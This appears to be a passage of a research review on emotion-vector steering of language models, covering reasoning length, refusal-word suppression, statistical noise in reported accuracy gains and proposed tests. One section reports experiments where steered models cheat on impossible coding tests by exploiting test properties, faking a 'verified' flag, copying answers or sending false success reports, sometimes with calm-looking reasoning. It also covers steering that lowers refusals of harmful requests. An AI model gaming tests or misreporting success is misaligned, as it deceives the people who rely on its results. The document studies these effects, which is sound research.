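Steering can change accuracy by changing how long a model reasons. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this with a vector unrelated to emotion in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. They studied models that write out their reasoning between two special markers before giving a final answer. A linear probe on the activations at the opening marker, before the model had written any reasoning, predicted the length of the reasoning with a correlation above 0.8 in several models.

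The researchers then looked for a direction that controls this length. They averaged the activations at the opening marker for each of the five difficulty levels in the MATH dataset. They then subtracted the easiest level's average from each of the other four. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and had larger magnitudes for harder problems.

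Subtracting the average of these vectors shortened the working and generally lowered accuracy, while the length of the final answer stayed the same. Adding the average lengthened the working, and adding a moderate amount also raised accuracy slightly, as the table shows (figures in per cent). AIME 2024 is a difficult school mathematics competition.

| Model | MATH-500, unsteered | MATH-500, steered | AIME 2024, unsteered | AIME 2024, steered |
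|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.77 | 83.00 | 28.33 | 29.58 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.17 | 92.65 | 50.42 | 55.00 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.67 | 94.05 | 61.25 | 67.08 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.05 | 94.67 | 63.75 | 67.50 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.90 | 96.03 | 65.42 | 66.67 |

The gains are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest gain, 5.83 points, is less than two problems. The agreement across five models is more convincing than any one model's result, although four of the five come from the same family. Stronger steering did not improve accuracy further and sometimes lowered it.

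According to Sheng and colleagues, their vector changes when the model stops its reasoning by changing the probability of the marker that ends it. An emotion vector could do the same if it overlaps with the reasoning-length direction. Suppose a joy vector of length 10 has a cosine of −0.15 with that direction. Adding it would subtract 1.5 along the direction. If Sheng and colleagues' vector had a length of 15, this would equal subtracting a tenth of it, which is within the range they tested. Neither they nor Sun, Li and colleagues report the cosine between an emotion vector and this direction.

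The evidence that emotion steering changes reasoning length is indirect, because Sun, Li and colleagues infer the change from the valid-answer rate and do not list token counts among their measures. When the model wrote stories, the valid-answer rate showed the opposite pattern, falling at the extremes, which they attribute to longer text. The same steering may therefore shorten output on one kind of task and lengthen it on another.

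*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes a result from the Mythos Preview system card. In tests where the model could take destructive actions, steering with vectors for negative emotions made it deliberate more and act destructively less often, while vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common. A vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect as one for "paranoia".

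Extra deliberation is therefore not specific to emotion. Peiris suggests that both vectors may shift the model towards its representation of a risky situation that calls for care. These tests measured an agent's actions, so they don't show whether the extra deliberation would help with mathematics. If a fear vector raised a mathematics score by making the model check its work, "perfectionist" would be a good comparison vector.

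A researcher could detect a change in reasoning length by counting the tokens in the working and the final answer separately, and recording how many responses hit the length limit. The limit matters because longer working can raise one part of the score while lowering the other. If steering makes an 1,800-token solution 20% longer, it exceeds a 2,000-token limit and becomes unreadable, even though the extra checking might have corrected a mistake.

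Token counts alone don't show that length caused the change in accuracy. To test this, a researcher could block the end marker until the steered working is as long as the unsteered working on the same question, then force an answer. If the gap in accuracy disappears, length was probably responsible.

### Words that lead the answer elsewhere

A vector can also change an answer by making particular words more or less likely. Sun, Yan and colleagues call this lexical mediation and propose that it explains how affect vectors influence refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, "I can't" appears in 77.1% of refusals and no helpful replies, while "Here" appears in 19.1% of helpful replies.

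Words typical of refusals lie towards the unpleasant and calm ends of the model's affect scales, so steering towards excitement makes them less likely. At a steering strength of 0.30, their combined probability as the first token fell from 89.6% to 65.4%. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 59.5%.

To test whether these words matter, the researchers chose 21 tokens typical of refusals or of helpful replies. They recorded the model's scores for these tokens at the start of the reply and reused them at every later step, so the scores stayed fixed as the model wrote. The table shows the refusal rate.

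| Steering | Tokens free | 21 typical tokens frozen | 21 random tokens frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 26.0% | 86.5% |
| Towards calm, strength 0.10 | 90.0% | 44.0% | 90.0% |

The words clearly matter for refusals, since freezing them removed most of the refusals and freezing random tokens removed none. Sun, Yan and colleagues also conclude that steering works through these words, but the table supports that less well. Steering raised the refusal rate by 3.5 points when the tokens were free and by 18 points when they were frozen. If steering worked only through the words, freezing them should have removed its effect. The frozen scores may already have included that effect, if the researchers recorded them with the steering vector applied. The researchers accept that steering may also work in other ways, such as by changing the model's planning or attention.

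The researchers also use lexical mediation to explain why weak arousal steering had little effect on mathematics. Llama solved 39.2% of MATH-500 without steering and between 37.8% and 38.8% at the four strengths they tested, up to 0.20 in either direction. The largest loss is 7 problems out of 500, which could be chance. The researchers did not repeat the freezing test on mathematics, so their only evidence for the explanation there is the lack of a clear effect.

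Anthropic's "desperate" and "calm" vectors also probably have little direct effect on the digits in a solution. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the words the "desperate" vector favours most include "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", while those for "calm" include "relax" and "thought". None of the top words for either vector is a number or an arithmetic sign.

Emotion steering could change a model's answer by changing a few ordinary words in its reasoning. In written-out reasoning, "Wait" often begins a check, while "Great" may close a step. If a joy vector made "Great" more likely after the first result, the model might skip the check and keep a wrong answer. This is speculation, but it would link emotional wording to reasoning length, since the marker that ends the reasoning is also a single token that steering could make more or less likely.

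At high steering strength, the words that become more likely are not always emotional. When Sun, Yan and colleagues steered Llama towards unpleasantness at a strength of 0.45, these included "edException", a fragment of a programming error message. At that strength, 84% to 94% of the outputs on the refusal tests were abnormal text, compared with less than 2% at strengths up to 0.20. It is hard to distinguish a change in word choice from general disruption when so much of the output is abnormal.

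One way to test whether an emotion vector interferes with the model's calculation or only changes its wording is to give the model a correct written solution and measure the probability of each token with and without the vector. If the probabilities change only for words such as "wait" and "great", the vector is probably affecting the wording. If the correct digits become less likely, it is interfering with the calculation.

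A stricter test would apply only the steering vector's direct effect on word scores. The researcher would calculate how much the vector raises or lowers each word's score at the output stage, then add those amounts to the scores from an unsteered run. If accuracy fell as much as it does under ordinary steering, this direct effect would be enough to explain the loss.

### Passing the tests without solving the problem

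Steering can also raise a coding score by making the model cheat. One of the impossible tasks that Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a very short time limit. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then submitted a faster program that exploited a mathematical property shared by all the test lists. This program passed the tests but did not work for lists in general.

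Suppose every test list is evenly spaced, like 2, 4, 6, 8. A program can then pass every test without doing what the task asked, by multiplying the average of the first and last numbers by the length of the list. For 2, 4, 6, 8, this gives 5 × 4 = 20, which is correct. For 2, 4, 6, 9, it gives 5.5 × 4 = 22, but the sum is 21.

The researchers steered the model with the "desperate" and "calm" vectors across a set of similar tasks. Adding "calm" made the model cheat less often, while subtracting it led to more cheating, with outbursts in capital letters and open talk of cheating. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning looked calm and methodical. Checking the answers for signs of emotion would therefore miss some of the cheating.

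On an ordinary benchmark, the same behaviour could look like an improvement. Suppose a set of 100 tasks contains 10 that the model can't solve but could cheat on. If it cheats on one of them without steering and on six with the "desperate" vector, its score rises by 5 points even though it writes no more working programs. This increase is larger than most of the gains reported for mild emotion steering.

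Cheating probably does not explain E-STEER's gains on HumanEval, because models normally see only the task description and a few examples, not the tests used for scoring. The risk is greater for agents that can run the tests, read the results and try again. To detect cheating, researchers can score each program on a second set of tests that the model never sees. They can also include impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating.

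Without steering, the activity of the "desperate" vector also rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in Mythos Preview, where signs of desperation built up over repeated failures and dropped when the model cheated on the test.

The activity of the "desperate" vector can fall even when the model's answer is wrong. Peiris describes a case from the same system card in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The vector's activity fell when the model settled on a trivial approach, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that the vectors may reflect the model's situation, such as having found a way forward, and that the situation might drive the cheating. That would explain the changes seen without steering, but the steering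 experiment shows that adding the vector also changes how often the model cheats.

A much smaller experiment suggests that the effect of calm steering depends on the task. *Emotion steering moves cheat* (2026), a post that LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with AI, tested Gemma-2-2B. In each scenario, the model was on its last attempt at an impossible coding test and faced shutdown if it failed. The experiment added or subtracted emotion vectors scaled to 0.15 of the typical residual-stream length. The table shows how often the model cheated in about 50 responses per setting.

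| How the model could cheat | Unsteered | Calm and confident added | Calm and confident subtracted | Calm alone added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a variable that marks the solution as verified | 26% | 44% | 4% | 22% |
| Copy the answer from a stored file | 46% | 8% | 0% | 13% |
| Send a false report of success to a website | 56% | 43% | Not reported | 55% |

Adding the combined vector made the model set the false variable more often but copy the stored answer less often. Calm alone reduced cheating or left it almost unchanged in all three tasks, which agrees with Anthropic's result. The calm and confident vectors were similar (cosine similarity 0.88), so the combination is less distinct from either one than its name suggests. In the copying task, steering in either direction reduced cheating, which general disruption might also do.

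The labels are the experiment's main weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response was a cheat, and its agreement with Claude Opus 4.7 was only moderate (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a second batch of responses to the variable task, Sonnet marked 80% of the unsteered responses as cheating and Opus marked 33%. With the combined vector added, Sonnet's rate fell to 53% and Opus's rose to 57%, so whether steering appears to reduce cheating depends on which model labels the responses.

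The length limit distorted an earlier result in the same project. A vector for authorised actions, unrelated to emotion, seemed to raise cheating by 14 points in a fourth task, where the model could add a false entry to a database. That run used 30 responses per setting with a limit of 600 tokens. At least 88% of the responses hit the limit, probably before some of them reached the code that would have shown cheating. With 100 responses per setting and a limit of 900 tokens, the effect disappeared.

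Researchers could run the model's code in a closed test environment and record whether it sets the variable or adds the entry, so the count would not depend on a judge's opinion. They would still need to count responses that hit the length limit separately, because those programs may have been cut off before the cheat.

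## Whether moderate positive or negative affect improves accuracy

The clearest gain from emotion steering on a reasoning test is 3.2 percentage points, for Qwen3-8B on logic questions at mildly pleasant settings. The gain could come from chance, a side effect that many unrelated vectors share, a real benefit of pleasant affect, or more readable answers. We can partly test the first two explanations with the published figures.

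### The gains in percentage points

The table shows the gains that Sun, Li and colleagues report, converted to percentage points. Where they give no unsteered score, the conversion uses assumed scores of 57.5% for single questions (the score in their sampled logic run) and 40% for the agent.

| Test | Best setting | Relative gain | Gain in points | Unsteered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, with sampling | Valence +3 and +6 | 5.6% | 3.2 | 57.5% |
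| Logic, gpt-oss-20b | Valence +3 | 4.8% | 2.6 | 54.5% |
| Logic, code and mathematics | Positive valence | 3.4% | 2.0 | 57.5% (assumed) |
| Logic, code and mathematics | Arousal +3 | 4.7% | 2.7 | 57.5% (assumed) |
| Logic, code and mathematics | Dominance, varying by task | Up to 14.5% | Up to 8.3 | 57.5% (assumed) |
| Agent | Valence −3 | 16.0% | 6.4 | 40% (assumed) |
| Agent | Arousal +3 | 16.7% | 6.7 | 40% (assumed) |
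| Agent | Dominance +3 | 28.0% | 11.2 | 40% (assumed) |

The same relative gain equals more percentage points when the baseline is higher. If the unsteered model averaged 75% on the three benchmarks, the valence gain would be 2.6 points.

### How much luck would add

E-STEER appears to use seven settings on each scale, from −9 to +9 in steps of 3, so six of them are not neutral. Even if steering does nothing, the best of those six scores will usually be higher than the neutral score by chance.

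The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of questions. For p = 0.575 and an assumed 500 questions, that is 2.2 points. The highest of six independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best gain is 1.27 × 2.2, or 2.8 points. Under these assumptions, chance alone would produce a best gain of at least 3.2 points about 44% of the time.

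The number of questions is unknown, but it probably isn't exactly 500, because scores on 500 questions move in steps of 0.2 points and a single run could give 57.4% or 57.6% but not 57.5%. The table shows how the expected best gain depends on the number of questions. Its last column assumes that only 10% of the answers change between right and wrong from one setting to another.

| Questions | Standard error of one score | Expected best gain, independent errors | Expected best gain, 10% of answers change |
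|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

If errors were independent, the researchers would need about 2,500 questions before a best-of-six gain of 3.2 points became a one-in-twenty event.

Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the gain expected from luck only if they all use the same setting. With three benchmarks of 500 questions each, the expected best gain from luck is 1.6 points if the researcher picks one setting for all three, but stays at 2.8 points if the researcher picks a separate setting for each. The best arousal setting was +3 throughout, so its 4.7% gain is harder to attribute to luck than the 3.4% gain for valence, whose best setting varied with task difficulty.

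Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gain as large as the 14.5% maximum for dominance on 500 questions. But this is the largest of several gains, each measured at its own best setting, and nearly 40% of the variation in accuracy on the arousal and dominance scales remained with random features.

### Why the same questions matter

The estimate of 2.8 points is probably too high for E-STEER. Every setting uses the same questions, so only those whose result changes can move the score. If b questions change from wrong to right and c from right to wrong,

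gain = (b − c)/n

and the standard error of this gain, if steering has no real effect, is √(b + c)/n.

If errors were independent, about 244 of 500 questions would have different results in two runs, and the standard error would be 3.1 points. If only 50 differ, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the best gain expected from luck falls to the 1.3 points in the table. A gain of 3.2 points would then mean that about 33 answers improved and 17 got worse. After adjusting for the choice among six settings, that result would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

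The main runs were done without random sampling, which makes each run repeatable, but accuracy can still shift by chance. Even a meaningless change to the activations will make some borderline answers right and others wrong.

In the random-feature check on LogiQA, the highest and lowest scores along valence were about 2 points apart, which gives a rough estimate of the actual noise. If that gap was pure noise, each setting's score had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, because the range of seven normal draws averages 2.7 standard deviations. Luck alone would then produce a best gain of about 0.9 points on average, and a gain of 3.2 points would be about three standard errors.

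This is the best statistical argument in the researchers' favour, though they don't make it. It has two weaknesses. Random features probably disturb the model less than a meaningful vector does, so they change fewer borderline answers. The 3.2-point gain also comes from a run with random sampling, which adds noise that the check probably did not have.

### A repeated peak at +3

The second model, gpt-oss-20b, offers a fairer test because the first model's result had already picked out valence +3, leaving one setting to compare with neutral instead of six. Accuracy at +3 was 2.6 points higher than at neutral, or 13 questions in 500. If about 50 answers switched between right and wrong, the chance of such a gain without any real effect is about 4%. If about 150 switched, it is about 15%. Sun, Li and colleagues could settle this by publishing how many answers switched in each direction.

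The fact that both models peak at +3 adds only limited evidence. Strong steering lowers accuracy in both directions, so the peak is likely to fall at −3, 0 or +3, and a second model would peak at +3 about one time in three by chance. A setting of +3 may also affect the two models to different degrees. The researchers note that the models differ in sensitivity even after the added vector is scaled to the residual stream.

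The repeat with random sampling is weaker evidence than the second model's results. If it used the same logic questions as the main run, it shows that the gain holds when answers are generated differently, but not that it would appear on new questions. The repeat on other benchmarks used new questions, but the reported comparison omits the neutral setting.

The logic gain is more likely real than not, but it is probably smaller than 3.2 points, because choosing the best setting inflates that figure.

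### Where unpleasant settings did best

Pleasant steering did not win on every measure. The table shows the best valence setting for six measures in the E-STEER experiments.

| Measure | Best valence setting | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single questions | Positive | 3.4% higher |
| Creativity of stories | +3 | 6.5% higher |
| Risk of harmful, biased or made-up output | −3 | 52.7% lower |
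| Share of the agent's plans that can run | −3 | 33.2% higher |
| Agent chooses the answer with the highest confidence | +3 | Not reported |
| Agent's overall success | −3 | 16.0% higher |

A slightly negative setting could plausibly help on tasks that need caution. Sun, Li and colleagues suggest that lower valence and arousal encourage more analytical processing, which would fit both the safer outputs and the better plans. The agent's other parts mostly did better when steered in the opposite direction. The decider made the most sensible choices among candidate answers at +3, and the executor completed more of its steps at higher valence. An agent with a slightly negative planner and a slightly positive decider might therefore do better than one that uses either setting throughout, but the researchers did not report such a combination.

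The agent's gain needs the same scrutiny as the logic gain. If the agent solves 40% of its tasks unsteered and the test has 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 points. Even if steering had no effect, the best of six settings would then be expected to score 6.2 points above neutral. A relative gain of 16.0% would be 6.4 points, only slightly more. Using the same tasks at each setting may reduce noise less here than on single questions, because an early change in the agent's plan can alter every later step.

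If the agent's gain is real, it would apply only to mild unpleasantness, since success fell sharply at the most unpleasant setting.

### The comparison with the Yerkes–Dodson law

Sun, Li and colleagues say their curves are consistent with established psychological theories. They cite the 1908 experiment behind the Yerkes–Dodson law, which in its popular form holds that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal.

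The American psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to enter a white box instead of a black one, and gave them an electric shock for a wrong choice. They varied the strength of the shock and used the lighting to make the boxes easier or harder to tell apart, then counted how many trials the mice needed to learn. Stronger shocks led to faster learning when the boxes were easy to tell apart. When the task was harder, a moderate shock worked best, and the best strength was lower for the hardest version. Later psychologists extended the pattern to arousal and performance in people.

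Yerkes and Dodson's experiment is only loosely comparable to E-STEER. They measured how fast animals learned under punishment, but a steered model doesn't learn during the test. They also varied the strength of a stimulus, which corresponds at best to arousal, so their result gives no reason to expect an inverted U for valence or dominance.

The law's more distinctive prediction is that the best level of arousal falls as tasks get harder. E-STEER did not find this. Moderately high arousal was best at every level of difficulty, though the settings were three units apart, so the experiment could have missed a small shift.

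An inverted U needs no psychological explanation, since even a random vector can produce one. A simple formula for accuracy at setting δ shows how:

accuracy = a + bδ − cδ²

where a is the unsteered accuracy, b is a slight tilt in favour of one direction, and c is how quickly disruption grows. The curve peaks at δ = b/(2c), where accuracy is b²/(4c) above neutral.

With b = 1.2 and c = 0.2, accuracy peaks at +3, where it is 1.8 points above neutral. At −9, it is 27 points below neutral. The calculation doesn't depend on what the vector represents, so the tilt could come from better reasoning, fewer unreadable answers, or a more useful opening word.

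The same formula can explain why accuracy on harder tasks peaked at valence settings nearer neutral. Harder problems usually need longer solutions, so c is larger. If c doubles to 0.4 while the tilt stays the same, the peak moves from +3 to +1.5 and the gain shrinks to 0.9 points.

Dominance is harder to explain this way. Its best setting moved from −6 on easier tasks to +3 on quantitative and scientific ones, and a larger c can move a peak closer to neutral but not past it. Either the tilt reverses between tasks, as the researchers' account of repeated checking implies, or one of the two peaks arose by chance.

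### Small gains from unrelated vectors

The formula also implies that, unless b is exactly zero, a small enough dose of any vector slightly raises accuracy in one direction and lowers it in the other. An accuracy gain from mild joy is therefore unremarkable unless it exceeds the gains from unrelated vectors, such as those for gardening or legal jargon.

The small MMLU gains that Yang and colleagues found with ordinary concepts in SteerScope are of this kind, since some vanished or became losses when the researchers reversed the vector. The researchers plot the results as curves without listing individual scores, so the size of the gains is hard to state precisely.

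The reversed vector did not improve accuracy, which rules out the explanation that any slight disturbance helps the model, perhaps by disrupting a recurring error.

SteerScope's design also rules out some other explanations. It scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, so more readable answers or longer reasoning could not have raised the score. SteerScope also tested each concept on the same 20 questions at every steering strength, which removes much of the luck described above.

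The gains may still have little to do with particular concepts. The benchmark's other MMLU curves average over 500 concepts. If the curves showing these gains do too, a gain in the average must come from something the vectors have in common. In every training pair used to make the vectors, one response worked in a concept that the instruction did not call for, while the other answered naturally. All the vectors might therefore share a component for digressing, and a small amount of it might improve accuracy by shifting the answer probabilities.

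Emotion vectors also share components, such as the difference between emotional and neutral text. To attribute a gain of 2 or 3 points to pleasantness, a researcher needs to know how often vectors for arbitrary concepts produce the same gain, each at its own best steering strength.

### What a vector made for reasoning achieves

Vectors aimed at the task itself show how much steering can improve accuracy. In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) built such vectors by recording a model's residual stream at the end of worked examples and contrasting it with the activations for wrong answers or random strings of characters. They then added the main direction of difference at the middle layer.

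The method improved accuracy on sentence completion in two small Pythia models, and on simple deduction and GSM8K in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The researchers call the Pythia gains slight, and they plot the accuracy curves without listing scores.

In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. The unsteered Mistral model added 2 and ½ and answered 2.5. The steered model first wrote that half of 2 is 1 bolt, then correctly answered 3.

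The selection problem is worse for the GSM8K result. The curve is jagged, and the example above comes from a strength of −2.6 in a range from −3 to 3. If Højer and colleagues tried steps of 0.1, as they did for the smaller models, they had 60 non-neutral settings to choose from. With 500 questions, 50% accuracy and independent errors, the best of those settings would show an expected gain of about 5 points by luck alone. The expected gain would actually be lower, because neighbouring strengths give similar answers. The researchers kept test questions apart from those they used to build the vectors, but they don't describe a separate set for choosing the strength.

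A vector built from deduction problems improved GSM8K performance almost as much as one built from GSM8K itself. The researchers take this as a sign that the vectors capture something general about reasoning. But the contrast was random strings, so the direction might equally represent ordinary text as opposed to gibberish.

Training a vector works much better than averaging activations. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze two models and trained only a vector at each layer. The vectors started at zero. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the vectors to make correct solutions more likely. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks.

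| Model | Unsteered, with sampling | Unsteered, no sampling | Trained vectors, with sampling | All weights trained, with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors worked nearly as well as training the whole model. A single vector at one middle layer brought the Qwen model to 40.0%.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The Llama model gained 14.1 points over its sampled baseline, but turning off random sampling without any vector gave 9.8 of those points, leaving 4.3. For Qwen, the remaining gain is 18.1 points. The vectors may therefore work partly by making the model less random. A pleasant vector could have the same effect in E-STEER's sampled logic run, raising the score without improving reasoning. Comparing that run's accuracy with the accuracy of the same settings without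 sampling would show whether it does.

Sinii and colleagues also found that, in Qwen, the vector at the last layer mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the word was "Step", and the effect was smaller. An emotion vector might also improve a score by making a useful opening word more likely. Researchers could test this by giving the unsteered model the steered model's first word.

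Steering trained with thousands of graded solutions at each step added between 4 and 18 points over the unsampled baseline. An emotion vector isn't fitted to the task, so it should add much less unless it happens to overlap with a useful direction. A gain of 2 or 3 points would be consistent with a modest overlap. Measuring the cosine between a joy vector and a trained reasoning vector in the same model would test for such an overlap.

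### A test that would confirm a benefit

A convincing test would fix the dose before anyone sees the final scores. Berg and Kaiser (2026) offer a useful starting point in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, although they studied which of two options a model prefers, not how accurately it answers. For each model, they found the strongest dose of a valence vector that changed the tone of the text while leaving it coherent. They expressed every dose as a fraction of that maximum and made positive and negative doses equal in length. A researcher could do the same and commit to, say, a third of the maximum in each direction based on tone alone.

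A researcher who tunes the steering strength for accuracy should use different questions for the final test. A strength of +3 might score 3 points above neutral on 500 tuning questions by chance, even if it has no real effect. Its expected gain on new questions would then be zero, so the chance result would not bias the final test.

The final test should compare answers question by question on a large set of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 percentage points at the 5% significance level, a paired test needs about 2,000 questions if steering changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of them, and about 3,900 if it does so on 20%. Recording unreadable answers separately and scoring generated programs on hidden tests would keep formatting failures and gaming of visible tests out of the comparison.

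Berg and Kaiser also injected random directions of the same length as the valence vector, but these are too weak a control for an accuracy test. At least 19 vectors for unrelated concepts should go through the same procedure as the joy vector, including choosing each one's best strength on the tuning questions. If the joy vector then improves accuracy on the held-out questions more than all 19 do, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 20.

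The test should also include several models from different developers. Berg and Kaiser tested seven models from five families and found a robust effect of hidden valence on choice in only five of the models. Sinii and colleagues found that even vectors trained for mathematics can lower accuracy when applied to a closely related model. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by about a third as much as that model's own vectors raised it. Researchers should extract the emotion vector separately in each model and use the same rule to set the dose in all of them.
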